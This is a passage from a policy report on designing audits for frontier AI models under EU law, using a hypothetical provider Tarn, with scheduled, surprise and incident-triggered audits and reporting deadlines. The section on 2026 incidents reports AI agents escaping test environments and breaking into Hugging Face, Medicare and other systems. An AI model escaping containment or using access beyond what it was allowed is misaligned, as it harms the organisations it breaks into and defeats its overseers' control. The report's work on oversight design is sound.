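The closest precedent in EU law is the outside check that Tarn's face-identification product would need. The EU added it to the AI Act in July 2026 as Article 75(1e), which Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces. It covers high-risk systems built on a model from the same company or group, and high-risk systems that form part of a very large online platform or search engine. Exceptions include AI in critical infrastructure and in products with their own EU safety laws, such as medical devices.

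Tarn would apply to the Commission, and the notified body would act on the Commission's behalf. If the body did the work badly, the Commission could withdraw the task with immediate effect.

This is quite close to a system in which the AI Office assigns and supervises private auditors. However, the provider pays the notified body directly instead of through a pooled fund, and the paragraph sets no deadline for the assessment.

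The same route does not exist for Tarn 2 itself, because Article 75(1e) covers AI systems. It applies only if Article 43 requires an outside assessment, which it does only for some high-risk systems. If Tarn sold access to Tarn 2 and built no high-risk product on it, the paragraph would never apply. Even for the face-identification product, the notified body would check the requirements for that product and would have no reason to ask whether Tarn 2 could help someone make a biological weapon.

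Adding "and models" to Article 75(1e) would not be enough. A notified body checks a system against detailed requirements, including those for data quality, accuracy and human oversight. Article 55 has no equivalent list for models, so lawmakers would also have to write one.

### How the EU approves medicines

Medicines are a more mature example. A company cannot sell a new medicine in the EU without approval. For many new medicines, the European Medicines Agency (EMA) assesses the evidence and the European Commission makes the final decision. EMA's *The evaluation of medicines, step-by-step* describes how two teams assess the application independently and other experts review how they conducted the assessments. A scientific committee then questions the company and adopts an opinion, which may recommend conditions of use.

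The committee has up to 210 days to assess a medicine, or 150 if it is of major public health interest. The clock stops while the company answers questions, usually for three months the first time and one month the second, so the assessment usually takes about a year in all. The Commission then has 67 days to decide, according to Mondaq's *EU Pharma Package*.

In 2022, pauses in EMA's review clock lasted longer on average than the agency's own assessment, and EMA became stricter about requests for extra time (Citeline's *EMA Tightens Clock-Stop Rules To Address Impact On Drug Approval Timelines*). An AI law should therefore limit the company's time as well as the authority's, or the official deadline will be a poor guide to the real wait.

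The EU is shortening the procedure. A reform that enters into force on 23 December 2026 (RAPS's *EU’s new pharmaceutical legislation to enter into force this month* (2026)) cuts the assessment to 180 days and the Commission's decision to 46, which lowers their combined limit from 277 days to 226. The new rules apply only from 2028 (EMA's *Reform of the EU pharmaceutical legislation*). Even the shorter limits would be too slow for Tarn, which might get approval for a model that its competitors had already replaced.

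EMA can also recommend a medicine before the evidence is complete. A European Commission (2006) regulation allows this conditional authorisation to meet unmet medical needs. The available data must show that the benefits outweigh the risks, and the company should be able to provide full data later (EMA's *Conditional marketing authorisation*). The authorisation lasts one year and is renewable. The company's remaining obligations are public, and EMA reviews them annually. Companies have sometimes delivered the missing studies late, so an expiry date is useful.

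Tarn could get a conditional clearance on similar terms, but the case for it would usually be weaker. A patient with no other treatment may reasonably accept an uncertain medicine, and gets both the benefit and most of the risk. Tarn's customers would get the benefit of Tarn 2, while the victims of a biological attack might never have used it. The Office could make an exception for a model that meets an urgent need, such as finding security holes before criminals do, and limit access to the people who need it.

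The division of work between EMA and the Commission would suit AI better. If members of the scientific panel published an opinion on Tarn 2 and the Commission then departed from that advice, everyone could see this and ask why. That would make it harder for the Commission to quietly clear a dangerous American model during a trade dispute.

### Deadlines, reasons and appeals

A deadline would let Tarn plan its launch and would keep the Office from putting off awkward decisions. But the hardest cases need the most time, and rushed officials may simply accept whatever the auditors recommend. For Tarn 2, the Office might have 20 working days to decide after the final audit report, plus 15 if a second review is needed. It could pause this period once, for at most 20 working days, while Tarn supplied missing evidence.

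If the Office misses its deadline, the law could treat its silence as clearance. This would give the EU a strong reason to hire enough staff, and no company would lose months in a queue. But models would be released with the least examination when the Office was busiest, and a company could try to overwhelm the Office with paperwork. Treating silence as refusal would be safer for the public, but companies would bear the consequences of the Office's delays.

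A compromise is to grant automatic clearance only if the auditors found no serious problem and reached the required assurance level. Otherwise, the model would stay off the market, a more senior official would have five working days to decide, and Tarn would get part of its fee back. The July amendments contain a similar duty to answer. If a national authority asks the AI Office to investigate certain AI systems, the Office has four months to announce that it will use its powers or explain why it won't.

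The Office should publish its reasons for every decision. Companies could then see what standard it applies, and outsiders could check whether it treats Tarn and Google alike. The main objection is that detailed reasons could expose trade secrets or show attackers where a filter is weak. The Office could publish a summary immediately and add the technical details after Tarn has fixed the weakness. EMA also publishes divergent opinions, with the names of the committee members who hold them. For AI, publishing the disagreement without the names may be better, since many of the experts may later want work from the companies they assess.

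Tarn should be able to appeal, because some refusals will be wrong even after a second review. Each appeal would take scarce experts away from other audits, but EMA keeps its appeals fairly short. A company has 15 days to request one, and new lead assessors then have up to 60 active days to review only the points it disputes. The company may not add new evidence. The same rule would work for Tarn, which could submit a new application if it had improved the filter. Tarn 2 should stay off the market during the appeal, because otherwise refused companies could appeal just to keep selling. Tarn could also go to the EU courts, but they would be reluctant to reassess the science.

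Tarn has no reason to appeal against a clearance, even a mistaken one, so if only companies can appeal, the process will never correct decisions that are too lenient. The scientific panel should therefore have the right to request a re-examination of a clearance within the same 15 days. Tarn could open the chat app during that time but should wait to publish the weights.

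## Scheduled audits

Suppose the AI Office clears Tarn 2 in May and the weights stay the same for the next year. In that time, two of the five people who watched for attacks on the filter move to Tarn 3, and the manager who could delay a launch leaves without a successor. Several contractors still have access to the weights, and attackers have had a year to develop new methods. Nobody would report any of this as an incident, so an audit on a fixed date may be the only way to find it.

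*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) compares how quickly different findings go out of date. Findings about the model age fastest, because jailbreaks and prompting methods keep improving. Logging, access control and monitoring change more slowly, and governance changes slowest. But governance can look sound while the technical controls fail. Before its 2017 data breach, the credit agency Equifax had risk registers and written incident procedures, yet attackers exploited known security holes that it had not fixed.

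The threat can also change even if the company doesn't. Gomez and colleagues note that in August 2025 Anthropic described cyberattacks in which people still closely directed its model. By November it had disclosed a state-sponsored campaign that relied far more on the AI. An auditor who had tested against the kind of attackers described in August would have needed to test again.

### Intervals in the Code of Practice

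Measure 7.6 of the Code of Practice requires a signatory to give the AI Office an updated Model Report at least every six months for any model that is among the signatory's most capable on the market. Measure 1.3 requires the signatory to assess its safety framework at least every 12 months, counting from the model's release. The signatory must check whether the framework suits its current models and those it expects over the next year, and whether staff have followed it.

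If Tarn released Tarn 2 in May, it would have to send the Office an update in November and assess its framework by the following May. Tarn would do both itself. It would also have to send the Office any new version of the framework, but the Code's rule on framework notifications does not mention the assessment.

Tarn could also skip the November update if the model's capabilities, behavior and tools had not changed. The other two exceptions cover a model that the company will surpass with a new release within a month and a model that counts as similarly safe or safer. Exempting unchanged models is a mistake if the update is meant to catch slow decay. Tarn would still have to update the report if it had reasonable grounds to think its safety argument no longer held, but someone would have to notice the problem first.

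Companies can reasonably object that audits on fixed dates produce paperwork about unchanged models and take engineers away from more useful work. That is a good argument against rewriting a long report every six months, but a much weaker one against trying again to break the filter, since a new attempt can find new weaknesses even if Tarn has changed nothing.

### The annual audit in Illinois

Illinois is the first US state to require annual independent audits of frontier AI developers. Its governor signed the law, SB 315, on 6 July 2026 despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to such state laws, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audit requirement starts a year later.

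The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Only those that, together with their affiliates, also had revenues above $500 million in the previous year need an audit. A company that qualifies later gets 90 days before the audit duty applies. Smaller developers have lighter duties, such as publishing basic information about each new model and reporting critical safety incidents. Tarn would probably be too small to need an audit.

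The auditor checks whether the company has complied with the law's section on safety frameworks. From 2028, the company must publish a framework, follow it and review it every year. The framework must cover ten topics, including risk thresholds, protection of the weights and the dangers of using models internally. The company must also publish a report with each new or substantially modified model. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, it sends the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use.

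This gives auditors plenty to check, but the company writes the framework. The law does not require the auditor to test a model, so a company with lax thresholds could pass by following them. If an EU audit worked this way, the AI Office would learn whether Tarn keeps its commitments but very little about whether those commitments are adequate.

The auditor's report must state whether the company substantially complied, explain any material deviations and assess the company's internal controls in detail. It must also describe the audit's methods and any conflicts of interest, and the lead auditor must sign it. The company then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy, and to send that copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. The law sets no deadline for the auditor to finish, so a report could describe practices that are many months old.

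Auditors can see all the material they reasonably need, without redactions, but the company may forbid them to take notes or copies. This protects trade secrets but makes the auditor's work harder to check afterwards. A first violation of the Illinois law can cost up to $1 million, and later ones up to $3 million. A federal standard could replace the Illinois rules only if it required audits at least as rigorous, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

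### Annual audits under the Digital Services Act

Article 37 of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) already requires each very large online platform or search engine to hire an independent auditor at least once a year. Holznagel (2025) explains in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* that the platform must give the auditor access to all relevant data and publish the report. The auditor gives an opinion on each duty, which can be positive, positive with comments, or negative. Unless the opinion is fully positive, the auditor also recommends improvements.

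The first two rounds of reports came out at the end of 2024 and 2025. The Dutch magazine Compact (2026) counts 19 services in the first round, all with negative conclusions except Wikipedia. In the second, 19 of 23 had negative opinions. KPMG (2026) reports that positive opinions rose from 72% to 79% between the rounds, while negative ones fell from 11% to 6%. These figures are compatible because a platform can fail a few duties and pass most others.

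KPMG itself audits platforms, and its figures may overstate the improvement. Its shares for the three kinds of opinion add up to 100% in both years, so they appear to leave out the duties on which auditors gave no opinion. Albert (2025), in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, describes how X changed auditors after the first round. Its first auditor, FTI Consulting, was the only one that round to give negative opinions on the duties to assess and reduce systemic risks. X refused to follow FTI's recommendations on those duties and hired BDO instead, which gave no conclusion wherever the Commission was investigating X. Some of X's negative opinions could therefore drop out of the statistics without X fixing anything.

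Three large accounting firms, EY, Deloitte and KPMG, carried out 17 of the first 19 audits. Albert found that auditors mostly checked whether platforms had procedures for managing systemic risks, and seldom whether the platforms had reached sensible conclusions. For example, the DSA requires a risk assessment before a platform launches a feature likely to have a critical impact on systemic risks. At least three auditors recommended clearer policies on when to carry out these assessments, but did not say whether a particular launch should have had an assessment.

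Vague criteria were part of the problem. In its report on Facebook, EY mostly copied the text of the law as its audit criteria and added Facebook's own definitions where they existed. Facebook defined "timely" handling of certain complaints, for example, as within 72 hours. Holznagel found no case in which EY interpreted the law itself or called one of Facebook's definitions inadequate. Under their contract, EY would not give opinions on legal interpretation.

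The auditors have a partial defence, because the systemic-risk duties are new and have no settled benchmarks. The EU's rules for these audits also tell auditors to base their criteria partly on information from the platform, including its benchmarks. Holznagel argues that this can only mean using compatible measurements, since auditors must assess compliance with the law, not the platform's reading of it. That is the better interpretation, but the rules should have been clearer.

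The auditors' industry group also advises firms to withhold an opinion in many cases where the Commission is investigating, because the Commission may have evidence the auditors haven't seen. This advice is less convincing, because auditors can state an opinion on the evidence they have, as FTI did, and an investigation is usually a reason to look harder.

An AI audit law could avoid much of this. The Commission would publish the criteria, and auditors would have to give an opinion on each one unless the provider withheld evidence. Tarn could not replace a critical auditor if the AI Office assigned the auditors.

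Because they are repeated, even the weaker DSA audits show which problems persist, which a single audit before launch could not do. KPMG lists terms and conditions, systems for reporting illegal content, and transparency reports among the areas that still caused trouble in the second round.

But the reports arrive late. Google (2025) published an audit of Google Play that covered June 2024 to May 2025, and the second round of reports came out in late November 2025, six months after that period ended.

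### How quickly an audit goes out of date

A delay of six months may not matter much for a complaints procedure, but it matters a great deal for an AI model. Suppose material changes to Tarn 2 arrive at random, every eight weeks on average. The chance that the version the auditors examined is still unchanged after t weeks is:

P = e^(−t/8)

After 8 weeks: e^(−1) ≈ 0.37

After 26 weeks: e^(−3.25) ≈ 0.04

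So the chance is 37% after eight weeks and only about 4% after half a year. Other parts of the company change more slowly. The average intervals in this table are invented, but the contrast between them is realistic:

| What the auditors examined | Average time between material changes | Unchanged after 8 weeks | After 26 weeks | After 52 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model version | 8 weeks | 37% | 4% | 0.2% |
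| Security arrangements | 40 weeks | 82% | 52% | 27% |
| Governance | 104 weeks | 93% | 78% | 61% |

More frequent audits do not ensure that the current model version has been examined. If auditors examined Tarn 2 once a year and did nothing in between, the version they examined would be current for about 15% of the year. With four audits a year, this would rise to 49%.

Companies often make several changes at once around a launch, which leaves longer quiet periods than the formula predicts. Gomez and colleagues put major model releases at roughly one every 110 days. If only those releases counted as changes, and they came at random, the chance of no change in 26 weeks would be 19%. That is still too low to rely on a half-yearly audit of the model alone.

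### Matching the interval to the subject

Brundage and colleagues recommend deep reviews once or twice a year for the parts of a company that change slowly, such as governance, safety culture, security and incident response. They would review releases and incidents as they happen, and use automated monitoring for things that can change daily, such as the model's configuration. An audit's conclusions would lapse or lose status when the conditions behind them changed, even if the next scheduled audit was months away. Information security and aviation have precedents for this, but AI companies change their products far more often, and there is no consensus yet on which changes should trigger it.

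Gomez and colleagues reach similar conclusions for internal auditors, who work for the company but report to its board. In most industries, internal auditors review high-risk areas about once a year, moderate risks every 12 to 24 months, and low risks every 24 to 36 months. Gomez and colleagues would keep the annual cycle as a baseline for AI companies and suggest quarterly or half-yearly audits mainly for the highest risks or after serious incidents. They also describe rapid reviews that take six to eight weeks. Under the assumptions above, even these would often finish after the model had changed again.

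Frequent audits also take time from the people who keep the model safe. Gomez and colleagues warn of "assurance fatigue", since every audit brings interviews, requests for documents and a list of problems to fix. Suppose an audit takes two weeks of work from each of 12 people at Tarn. One audit a year would take 24 person-weeks, and four would take 96, which is more than two full-time staff work in a year. At a small company, the people busy with audits may be the same ones who should be repairing the filter.

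Tarn's internal auditors could reduce this burden by keeping evidence in order throughout the year. The outside auditors could reuse some of that evidence after checking a sample, but they should not adopt the internal auditors' conclusions, because those auditors work for Tarn.

### A yearly plan for Tarn

A calendar suits governance, staffing, security, monitoring and incident response. It also suits new tests of the model with methods that did not exist at release. It does not suit a claim that a particular version is safe, which should last only as long as that version and its safeguards do. If Tarn released Tarn 2 in May, its first year might look like this:

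| When | What the auditors do | Auditors' time |
|---|---|---|
| All year | Automatically compare the running version with the audited one | Little, unless there is an alert |
| November | Attack the filter with current methods, run new capability tests and try to break into Tarn's systems | 4 people for 3 weeks |
| The following May | Review governance, staffing, security, incident response and computing records across the whole company | 5 people for 6 weeks |
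| Two random dates | Make unannounced checks | 1 person-week each |

The auditors would spend 44 person-weeks (12 + 30 + 2) on each provider, or about one full-time auditor per provider. The November tests would come in time for Tarn's Model Report update, and the May review could use Tarn's yearly framework assessment. Both reports should be ready within about four weeks of the last test.

The May review should cover the company only once, even if it sells six models, because the same board oversees them all. If Tarn wants to release Tarn 3 in September, the auditors can reuse the governance findings from May and concentrate on the new model. Older models should stay in the plan as long as customers can use them, perhaps with fewer tests.

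Tarn will sometimes ask to postpone an audit because a launch is coming up. The law could allow one delay a year of up to four weeks, but a busy company should not be able to delay its audit indefinitely. The weeks before a launch are also when staff are most likely to skip procedures.

### Unannounced checks

A fixed date gives Tarn time to prepare. It can close old accounts in April, lend extra people to the monitoring team in May and take them back in June. Closing the accounts is useful, but the auditors will get too favourable an impression of the rest of the year.

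Suppose the monitoring team is badly understaffed for ten weeks of the year, none of them near the scheduled audits. One check on a random date has a 19% chance of falling in that period. With the two checks in the plan, the chance is 35%, and with four it is 57%:

1 − (42/52)⁴ ≈ 0.57

These checks can be short. An auditor might visit and ask which version is running, who can reach the weights, and what staff did about the last 20 alerts. Other auditors could send test requests through ordinary customer accounts. This would not disturb Tarn, and it would show what the filter does when nobody at the company expects a test. Thorough capability tests don't suit these checks because they take too long to set up.

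Surprise visits create a security problem because someone could pose as an auditor to get into the building. The AI Office should give Tarn a list of approved people in advance and a number to call, without revealing the date. Tarn should also be able to postpone a visit for a day or two during a real attack, as long as it preserves its records in the meantime.

Auditors can use logs to check days when they weren't there. Brundage and colleagues suggest sampling the logs at random to detect missing or selectively disclosed information. The auditors could pick 15 past dates and ask who was on duty and how quickly they answered each alert. Tarn could still alter the logs, so it should send a hash of each day's log to the AI Office every night. The hashes would let the auditors detect later changes without revealing the logs' contents to the Office.

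## Triggered audits

Suppose a company in Bremen sells bookkeeping software built on Tarn 2. In September it notices that the model has opened files belonging to the wrong customers. Tarn's next scheduled tests are in November, and they will focus on the biological filter. A triggered audit would let auditors investigate the problem immediately.

The AI Office can already evaluate a model after almost any serious warning, but it doesn't have to. An audit law should require a quick first assessment of every credible warning and a full investigation of only a few.

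### Events that could start an audit

| Event | Evidence needed to start | What exists today |
|---|---|---|
| Serious incident | The provider's report, or a credible account from the victim | Providers must report it |
| Near miss | Logs of what happened and what stopped it | No separate reporting duty |
| Theft of model weights | Unexplained transfers or logins, or a copy found elsewhere | The Code requires a report within five days |
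| Capability above a set level | A test that others can repeat, with the tools and token budget | The Code may require an updated Model Report |
| Qualified alert | A reasoned statement backed by most of the scientific panel | Article 90; named in Article 92 as a reason to evaluate |
| Downstream provider's complaint | A reasoned complaint, with documents if possible | Article 89(2) |
| Whistleblower's report | A specific claim that auditors can check against records | An anonymous channel to the AI Office |
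| Outside research | The method, the results and the model version | No formal procedure |

Article 92 lets the Office investigate systemic risks "in particular" after a qualified alert (artificialintelligenceact.eu), wording that allows for other reasons too. Any of the eight events in the table could therefore lead to an evaluation today if it points to a systemic risk, but an automatic audit after any of them is only a proposal. The Office will probably ask for documents first and, according to Mondaq, can escalate to an evaluation if the answers are inadequate.

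A capability trigger can fire even if Tarn changes nothing. In October, for example, researchers in Leuven might find a better way to prompt Tarn 2 that raises its score on the laboratory problems above the limit for clearance. The auditors should first try to repeat the result, because one high score could be luck. If they succeed, the clearance rests on the false assumption that Tarn 2 can't score above the limit.

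### Alerts, complaints and whistleblowers

The scientific panel may issue a qualified alert if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk" at EU level or meets the conditions for a systemic-risk model (European Commission's *Article 90*). The alert must describe the facts and the panel's reasons, and at least a simple majority of the members (currently 31 of 60) must support it. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025), the Office then has two weeks to launch a measure or close the alert. If it asks the panel for more information, the two weeks start only when the alert is complete.

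The panel can also get evidence from a provider, but slowly. A member leading one of its tasks needs the support of a third of the panel to ask for a formal information request. The Office has two weeks to process that request too, and the provider then needs time to answer. An alert is much better suited to a danger that builds over months, such as a steady rise in biological ability, than to an ongoing break-in.

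The Bremen company could use Article 89(2), which lets downstream providers complain that a model provider has infringed the Act. It would have to give its name, explain why it qualifies and set out the alleged infringement, according to the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026). Besides showing that Tarn 2 opened the wrong files, the company would have to argue that Tarn had neglected a duty, such as assessing and reducing systemic risks. An audit trigger should require less, because a customer can see that a model has malfunctioned but can rarely tell why.

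Someone who is harmed by a model but hasn't built anything on it has even fewer options. The European Commission's public *AI Act complaints tool* excludes infringements of Articles 53 to 55. Signatories of the Code must make it easier for third parties to report serious incidents to them or to the authorities, but a victim may not know whose model caused the harm.

Staff and contractors can use an anonymous whistleblower tool. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* describes a secure inbox that lets the Office ask follow-up questions without learning who the person is. An insider may know exactly where to look. For example, if an engineer reports that Tarn left a failed biology test out of its Model Report, an auditor can check the computing logs in a day.

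An audit could reveal the engineer as the whistleblower, especially if only four people knew about the test. The Office could hide what prompted the audit by making it part of an unannounced visit and requesting the logs of several tests. The Code gives whistleblowers weak protection, since it mentions non-retaliation only as one example of a healthy risk culture.

### Reporting deadlines and near misses

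The AI Office's Code sets different deadlines for a first report depending on the type of harm. A triggered audit would also start with a different question for each type of harm.

| What the model led to, directly or indirectly | First report due within | What auditors should ask first |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | Can the model still reach the affected systems? |
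| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft or self-exfiltration of weights | 5 days | Who has access now, and to what? |
| A person's death | 10 days | Did a safeguard fail, or was there none? |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days | Has the same thing happened to other people? |

A reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough. The first report covers the basic facts and the company's response, but the root-cause analysis can come later. The signatory must send an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved. The final report is due within 60 days of resolution, so if Tarn took three months to resolve an incident, the Office might wait five months for a full explanation. Auditors should start looking for the cause themselves well before then.

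The deadlines start only when the signatory learns of its model's involvement, so a company with poor monitoring can report an incident long after it happens and still meet them.

The Act's definition of a serious incident leaves a bigger gap. It covers an incident or malfunction that "directly or indirectly leads to" one of the listed harms, and many of the terms are vague (DLA Piper, 2025). Suppose Tarn 2 tries to delete a hospital's backups and an administrator stops it in time. Tarn probably wouldn't have to report it because nobody was harmed, even though the fault is the same as if the deletion had succeeded.

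The Code defines near misses as situations in which a serious incident could have happened but did not. *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026) points out that a near miss can require a signatory to reassess its framework or update its Model Report. The Office receives the updated report, so it may learn of a near miss that way, but only if the signatory first decides that the near miss is important enough to require an update.

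Even a successful break-in may not clearly count as a serious incident. The Code sets a reporting deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches, but the Act's list of harms does not mention them, and the Code gives the Act's definitions priority. A company could therefore argue that a breach without serious damage does not qualify. That argument would often fail if the breach exposed personal data, because data protection is a fundamental right in the EU.

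The Office can still ask about near misses. In the autumn it asked OpenAI and Anthropic about every case in which a model had breached containment, and some of the questions came from the scientific panel (the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*). An audit law should make reporting such cases routine, so that the Office does not have to wait for a scandal before it asks.

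### The incidents of 2026

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. The company had told the police but did not know whose agent it was. Five days later, OpenAI said its own models were responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The models had escaped a test environment and compromised part of Hugging Face's production infrastructure (Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026)).

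Accounts differ on how the EU learned of the incident. Commission officials said OpenAI had informed them before it became public (The Indian Express, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*). Brando Benifei, the European Parliament's rapporteur for the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of it from a company blog post (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). The officials were in a better position to know, but they gave no date, so outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI met the Code's five-day deadline.

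Lawyers also disagree about whether OpenAI had to report the break-in. *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* (Küsters) argues that it probably falls outside the reporting rules because Article 2(8) exempts testing before a model goes on the market. But the Digital SME Alliance's *After an AI broke into Hugging Face* points out that one of the models, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already available in Europe. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that this incident was reportable but that future ones may not be.

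That seems right. The other model was unreleased, and if it had acted alone, Küsters would have a much stronger case. The Code helps a little, because its reporting commitment covers a model's whole lifecycle, but it is voluntary. An audit law should count any break-in by a provider's model as a serious incident, whether or not the model is on sale. The trigger would then have applied to OpenAI by 21 July at the latest.

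Within days, on 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had got into the systems of three real organisations during cybersecurity evaluations. Help Net Security attributes this to a configuration error that left supposedly isolated test environments connected to the internet. The Commission officials said Anthropic, too, had told them before the news became public.

The same serious-incident trigger would have applied. But if lawmakers required proof of serious harm, the case might count only as a near miss, depending on the damage the models did. Either way, the auditors would check how Anthropic isolates its tests, who confirms that the isolation works, and whether other tests had the same fault. They would not need to test Claude's knowledge of biology.

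The authorities took much longer to learn of the third case. An OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, in June, but the government learned of it only in September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". An audit trigger that required serious harm might therefore not have covered it.

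At least two months passed between the breach and the notification. A five-day deadline would have removed most of that delay if OpenAI knew in June, but would have made no difference if it found out only in September. In that case, auditors should ask why its monitoring missed the breach. An EU trigger should also cover incidents abroad, because customers in Europe may depend on the same model and monitoring.

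Outside researchers uncovered two further cases. Between 11 May and 2 July, 3,103 agents that identified themselves as OpenAI systems made 14,666 edits to a German wiki for developers and used it as a noticeboard (ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI* (2026)). Other researchers said that OpenAI's agents had targeted RubyGems, a software registry, in May. OpenAI replied that the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and that the company could not confirm any attempt to exploit security flaws. A Commission spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI had filed no formal report on RubyGems (Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*).

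It is less clear whether OpenAI reported the wiki incident. When asked about it, a Commission spokesperson said the Commission had received an incident report from OpenAI, and Hennis takes this to mean a report on the wiki. Euractiv later wrote that OpenAI had not reported the wiki incident. The spokesperson may have meant the Hugging Face report, which would explain the contradiction.

Neither case clearly meets the Act's definition of a serious incident, but both suggest that OpenAI could not fully control or track its agents. The outside-research trigger would have applied to both. By October the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the hacks, although Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the Act covers models that escape from a test.

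### From first assessment to closure

The company in Bremen reports the misplaced files to the AI Office. Two people there, one of them a technical specialist, should have three working days to make a first assessment of whether the report is credible, whether the problem is still going on and how bad it could get. Two weeks, the limit for a qualified alert, would be too long, given that the agent at Hugging Face carried out tens of thousands of actions over a single weekend, according to Axios.

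They can then close the case and give their reasons, ask for more evidence, or open an audit. If they are unsure and the possible harm is severe, they should open an audit. For the Bremen files, they would probably ask Tarn for its logs that day and open an audit if the logs showed the same thing happening to other customers.

The Office should appoint a different lead auditor from the one who examined Tarn 2 before release. The original team knows the model better and should answer questions, but it may be reluctant to find that it missed something in the spring.

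The auditors should investigate only the suspected fault: how Tarn 2 gets permission to open files, and whether Tarn tested this for products with many customers. They have no reason to repeat the biology tests. If they find that Tarn had known about the problem for six weeks, they may need to examine its incident reporting too. They should give written reasons for widening the audit, because otherwise every small complaint could lead to an inspection of the whole company.

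In the meantime, Tarn could switch off file access for products like the one in Bremen and leave the chat app alone. Such a limit should expire after four weeks unless the Office renews it, because a long investigation can hurt a company as much as a penalty. If the model's weights were stolen, limits on Tarn's own service would not affect the stolen copy. The auditors would have to work out what the thief could do without the filter, and Tarn would have to secure its other models before the thief could try again.

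Four weeks should be enough for most audits of a single fault, with one extension of two weeks. To close the case, the auditors should identify the cause, try to reproduce the fault after Tarn's repair, and search the logs for earlier examples. If they cannot find the cause, they should say so in their report, and the Office should either keep the limit in place or add the problem to the November tests. The Bremen company should also hear the result, since it may have stopped selling its software while waiting for it.

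### How sensitive the triggers should be

Lawmakers have little experience to draw on in deciding which incidents should trigger an audit. As of July 2025, China and the EU were the only jurisdictions with mandatory incident reporting for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). Auditors would spend most of their time on trivial cases if every near miss led to an audit, but requiring proven harm would delay audits until after the damage was done.

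A near miss that could have killed people should start an audit by itself. For lesser ones, the Office could count how many a model has in each quarter. Suppose a sound model averages one per quarter and a model with a new fault averages four, and that they occur independently. The chance of reaching a threshold of k near misses, for an average of λ, is:

P = 1 − e^(−λ) × (1 + λ + λ²/2! + … + λ^(k−1)/(k−1)!)

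| Near misses that start an audit | Chance of missing a faulty model in one quarter | Chance of auditing a sound model in one quarter | False alarms a year among 20 sound models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9% | 26% | 21 |
| 3 | 24% | 8% | 6 |
| 5 | 63% | 0.4% | 0.3 |

With a threshold of five, auditors would almost never respond to a false alarm, but they would miss a faulty model in most quarters. With a threshold of two, they would catch nearly all faulty models but have 21 false alarms a year. If each false alarm led to a four-week audit by three people, the audits would take 252 person-weeks a year, or nearly six full-time staff. If each led only to a first assessment of two person-days, all 21 would take about eight person-weeks. The Office can therefore use a sensitive trigger for first assessments, as long as it is stricter about opening audits.

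Real near misses also come in clusters, since one badly designed product can cause ten in an afternoon. The assessors should count those as one problem. They should also adjust for usage, because a widely used model will have more near misses than a rarely used one.

A count has a more serious weakness: a provider can keep it low by not reporting. Suppose a triggered audit would cost Tarn €300,000 in staff time and lost sales, and a hidden incident has a 20% chance of coming out. If it does, Tarn pays for the audit anyway, plus a penalty. For an audit cost C and a chance of discovery p, hiding the incident is the more expensive choice only if:

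penalty > C × (1 − p) / p

€300,000 × 0.8 / 0.2 = €1.2 million

If whistleblowers and outside researchers raised the chance of discovery to 50%, a penalty above €300,000 would be enough to make honest reporting the better choice for a company. They therefore make honest reporting more attractive even at companies where nobody uses the whistleblower tool.

Lowering the legal risk of reporting would also help. The Code recognises that reporting a serious incident "is not an admission of wrongdoing", although act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* doubts whether this principle will hold in practice. An audit law could guarantee that companies are not fined for promptly reporting a near miss. It could also limit the response to a first assessment unless the near miss was severe or part of a pattern. It should not excuse the underlying fault, or companies would report problems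 without fixing them. If Tarn knew about a near miss but the Office heard of it from someone else, that alone should be enough to start an audit.

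## Re-audit after a model update

Tarn changes how Tarn 2 gets permission to open files, which repairs the fault that the Bremen company found. In October Tarn gives the model a calendar tool, and in November it trains the model further on programming tasks. Customers still see the name Tarn 2, but the model now differs in three ways from the one the auditors examined before release.

Nobody could repeat the whole audit after every such change. If Tarn makes a material change every eight weeks on average, it makes about 6.5 a year, and at ten weeks each the audits would take 65 weeks. An audit law therefore needs a way to identify which conclusions an update has undermined, so that auditors repeat only the work that supports those conclusions.

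### What a model's name leaves out

Tarn can separately change Tarn 2's weights, system instructions, tools, filter and limit on running compute per task. Ristea and Mavroudis add to this list the documents a service looks up before answering, the hardware and the serving software. A change to any one of these can matter to an audit, even if the rest stay fixed. For example, a larger token budget raised Tarn 2's score on the laboratory problems with the same weights.

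OpenAI's configuration identifiers don't reliably show which changes matter. Ristea and Mavroudis saw between 37 and 223 identifiers per model name, so a law that required a re-audit whenever the identifier changed would trigger one almost constantly.

Poor records also make it harder to investigate harm. In late December 2025, reports emerged that xAI's model Grok could generate sexualised images of minors, and the European Commission opened proceedings. According to Ristea and Mavroudis, it is still unclear which version produced the images and which version xAI released to fix the problem.

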